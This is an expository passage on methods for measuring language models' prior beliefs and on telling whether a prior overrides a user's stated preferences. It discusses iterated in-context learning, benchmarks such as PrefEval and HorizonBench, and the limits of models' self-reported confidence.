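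A model can recognize a view once somebody describes it, even if it had given that view a prior of one in a million. Recognition therefore doesn't prove that the model would have considered the view unprompted. The description may also contain more information than the person's answers did. The table is only a starting point for a model that combines several of these faults.

### Measuring a prior directly

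The no-answers baseline depends on how the researcher asks for it, and a model's stated expectations can differ from those behind its predictions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) instead infers the prior from a chain of judgments. Psychologists developed this method for people, who often can't report their own priors.

In one task, GPT-4 learns a man's current age and predicts how long he will live. A program then picks a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and presents it as the age of another man. As the steps repeat, the starting age matters less and less, until the predictions reflect only what GPT-4 expects of men in general. If h is a hypothesis, such as a lifespan, and d is the data, such as an age, the chain alternates between

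draw h from p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

draw d from p(d | h)

This is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a joint distribution by drawing each part given the other. In the long run, each value of h appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability, p(h).

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The lifespan chains settled after about 2 steps and the film revenue chains after 11. To check the method, they measured GPT-4's prior for how strongly causes promote or prevent an effect, then used it to predict a separate set of GPT-4's judgments. The correlations were 0.86 for promoting causes and 0.79 for preventing ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a flat prior. The improvement was small for promoting causes, and for preventing causes the average error was slightly larger than with the flat prior.

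The method assumes that the model draws its answers at random from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how the method can produce a "false prior" when the model doesn't answer this way. In another task, the model sees ten coin flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 more. The program then uses that prediction to generate the next ten flips. GPT-4's chains mostly ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 expected nearly every coin to be heavily biased.

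But a model with no expectations about coins would give the same result. Suppose it always predicts the proportion it saw, so 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. Chance moves the proportion up and down until all ten flips come out the same, and after that the proportion can't change. The share of chains that end at 100% heads equals the starting proportion of heads.

Cui and Yu therefore vary the starting value, because a real prior leads to the same final distribution from any start. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini's final distribution depended on the start, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not. The two Claude models' distributions centred on 50% heads rather than the extremes. In the lifespan task, all the models converged. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so it is unclear whether its coin result was an artefact.

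The same procedure could measure a prior about film endings. The model would see that a viewer chose the description that reveals the ending in 3 of 10 pairs, predict her next 100 choices, and then receive ten choices generated from that prediction. The starting count would have to vary between runs. Otherwise the procedure could produce a false prior in which most viewers always or never want endings revealed, which would be easy to believe about taste.

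Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, read the prior from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. They model the log odds on prompt i as

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

where u is a prior shared by all the prompts and δᵢ is the evidence in this one. They choose prompts that contain no evidence for any answer, so δᵢ is zero and u is roughly the average of the log odds. Some of these prompts are ambiguous questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, where the possible answers fit the stereotype, go against it or state that the answer is unknown.

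Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for religion and disability, but different priors behind them. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown" and leaned towards the stereotype with the rest. On disability, it gave "unknown" little probability and made unsupported guesses in both directions. A single score for how strongly a model expects common preferences could hide a similar difference.

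The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and Cheng and colleagues tried it only on three models with up to 4 billion parameters. They leave prompts that contain evidence to future work, although the effect of a person's answers would be such a δ. *AutoElicit* (2024) partly addresses this gap. It fits a simple statistical model to a language model's predictions to extract both a prior and a posterior, then tests whether the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. This works only if the simple model describes the predictions well.

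### Failures that look like an override

A model may have lost track of the answers in a long conversation. Zhao and colleagues studied this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 preferences, each paired with a request. A generic reply to the request would probably violate the preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request. In some runs they added a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them. The table shows how often models followed the preference when recommending restaurants to travellers.

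| | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

The reminder gives no evidence about what the user likes, so it should hardly affect a model that already weighs the evidence properly. GPT-4o's jump after 10 turns means that it could find and follow the preference but normally did neither. After 300 turns the reminder helped much less, which suggests that GPT-4o then had trouble finding the preference at all. These models are old, but it is still useful to test whether the error disappears when the person's answers are placed directly before the question, with a reminder.

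*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 frontier models and separates forgetting a preference from failing to update it. Simulated users talk to an assistant for six months, during which life events change some of their preferences. One user tells the assistant she has become a chief executive, but doesn't say then that she now prefers direct advice to Socratic discussion. The researchers kept a question only if five models got it wrong without the conversation history. A model that followed a similar prior would therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing, and ten of the 25 scored below that. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

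Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so losing track of a long history can't explain their errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. That looks like a failure to update, although the models often relied on the user's own earlier statement rather than a prior from training. The added sentence may also have supplied information missing from the history. A promotion doesn't show that someone now wants direct advice, and only some histories contained later remarks that expressed the new preference.

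The person may also be inconsistent. Suppose the person with 40 held-out answers expresses their settled view 90% of the time. Then about 3 of the 10 disagreement items are slips, where the answer doesn't match that view. Even a model that knew every settled view would correct only about 7 of the 10, and would get about 1 of the other 30 wrong. Correcting 3 is still poor, but less so than if all 10 could be corrected.

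Asking the disagreement questions again helps. If the person repeats an answer, the probability that it reflects a settled view rises from about 68% to 95%. The second round should not come months later, because views change. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that after 17.5% of planned life events, at least two of six related preferences had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may reflect inconsistent answers rather than changed views.

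With simulated users, a researcher can calculate exactly how much noise in their choices limits prediction accuracy. In one test by Xu and colleagues, simulated diners chose so erratically that even a predictor that knew their tastes perfectly would have been right only 66% of the time. A steered Llama model reached 61%, about 70% of the way from guessing to that limit. When the prompt listed the diners' earlier choices instead, Llama reached only 52%, so noise does not explain why it fell so far below the limit in that case.

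Finally, the person's answers may carry no information about the held-out questions. The researcher can check this with a separate learner. If neither the learner nor the model predicts the disagreement items better with the person's own answers than with a stranger's, the researcher needs to ask different questions before concluding that a prior overrode the answers.

### Why stated confidence is a poor alarm

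Asking a model how sure it is would be much easier than running these tests, but is not a reliable substitute for them. The model's confidence depends on the same prior and the same weighing of evidence as its prediction, so a fault in either distorts both. In the film viewer example, confidence is higher when the model overrides her answers than when its default is justified. After six choices, the model with the overconfident prior is 94% sure that she wants the ending hidden, when the correct figure is 43%. A model with an accurate prior is correctly 86% sure after three choices.

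Casanova and colleagues found that wrong definitions hardly lowered the models' reported confidence and that the most confident errors were the hardest to correct. They had the models write their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 beside each answer, because some commercial models don't provide access to their internal probabilities. This number may not match the probabilities behind the model's choices.

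Comparing confidence with accuracy on disagreement items would also be unfair. A well-calibrated model is still wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% sure, and disagreement items pick out exactly those cases because they are the ones the baseline got wrong. Using contested questions avoids this problem.

How much a model's confidence changes when the answers change is more informative than how high it is. For example, after seeing the viewer's six choices, a model might be 94% sure that she wants the ending hidden, and 95% sure after seeing the opposite choices. The reversal formula then gives her choices a combined likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.
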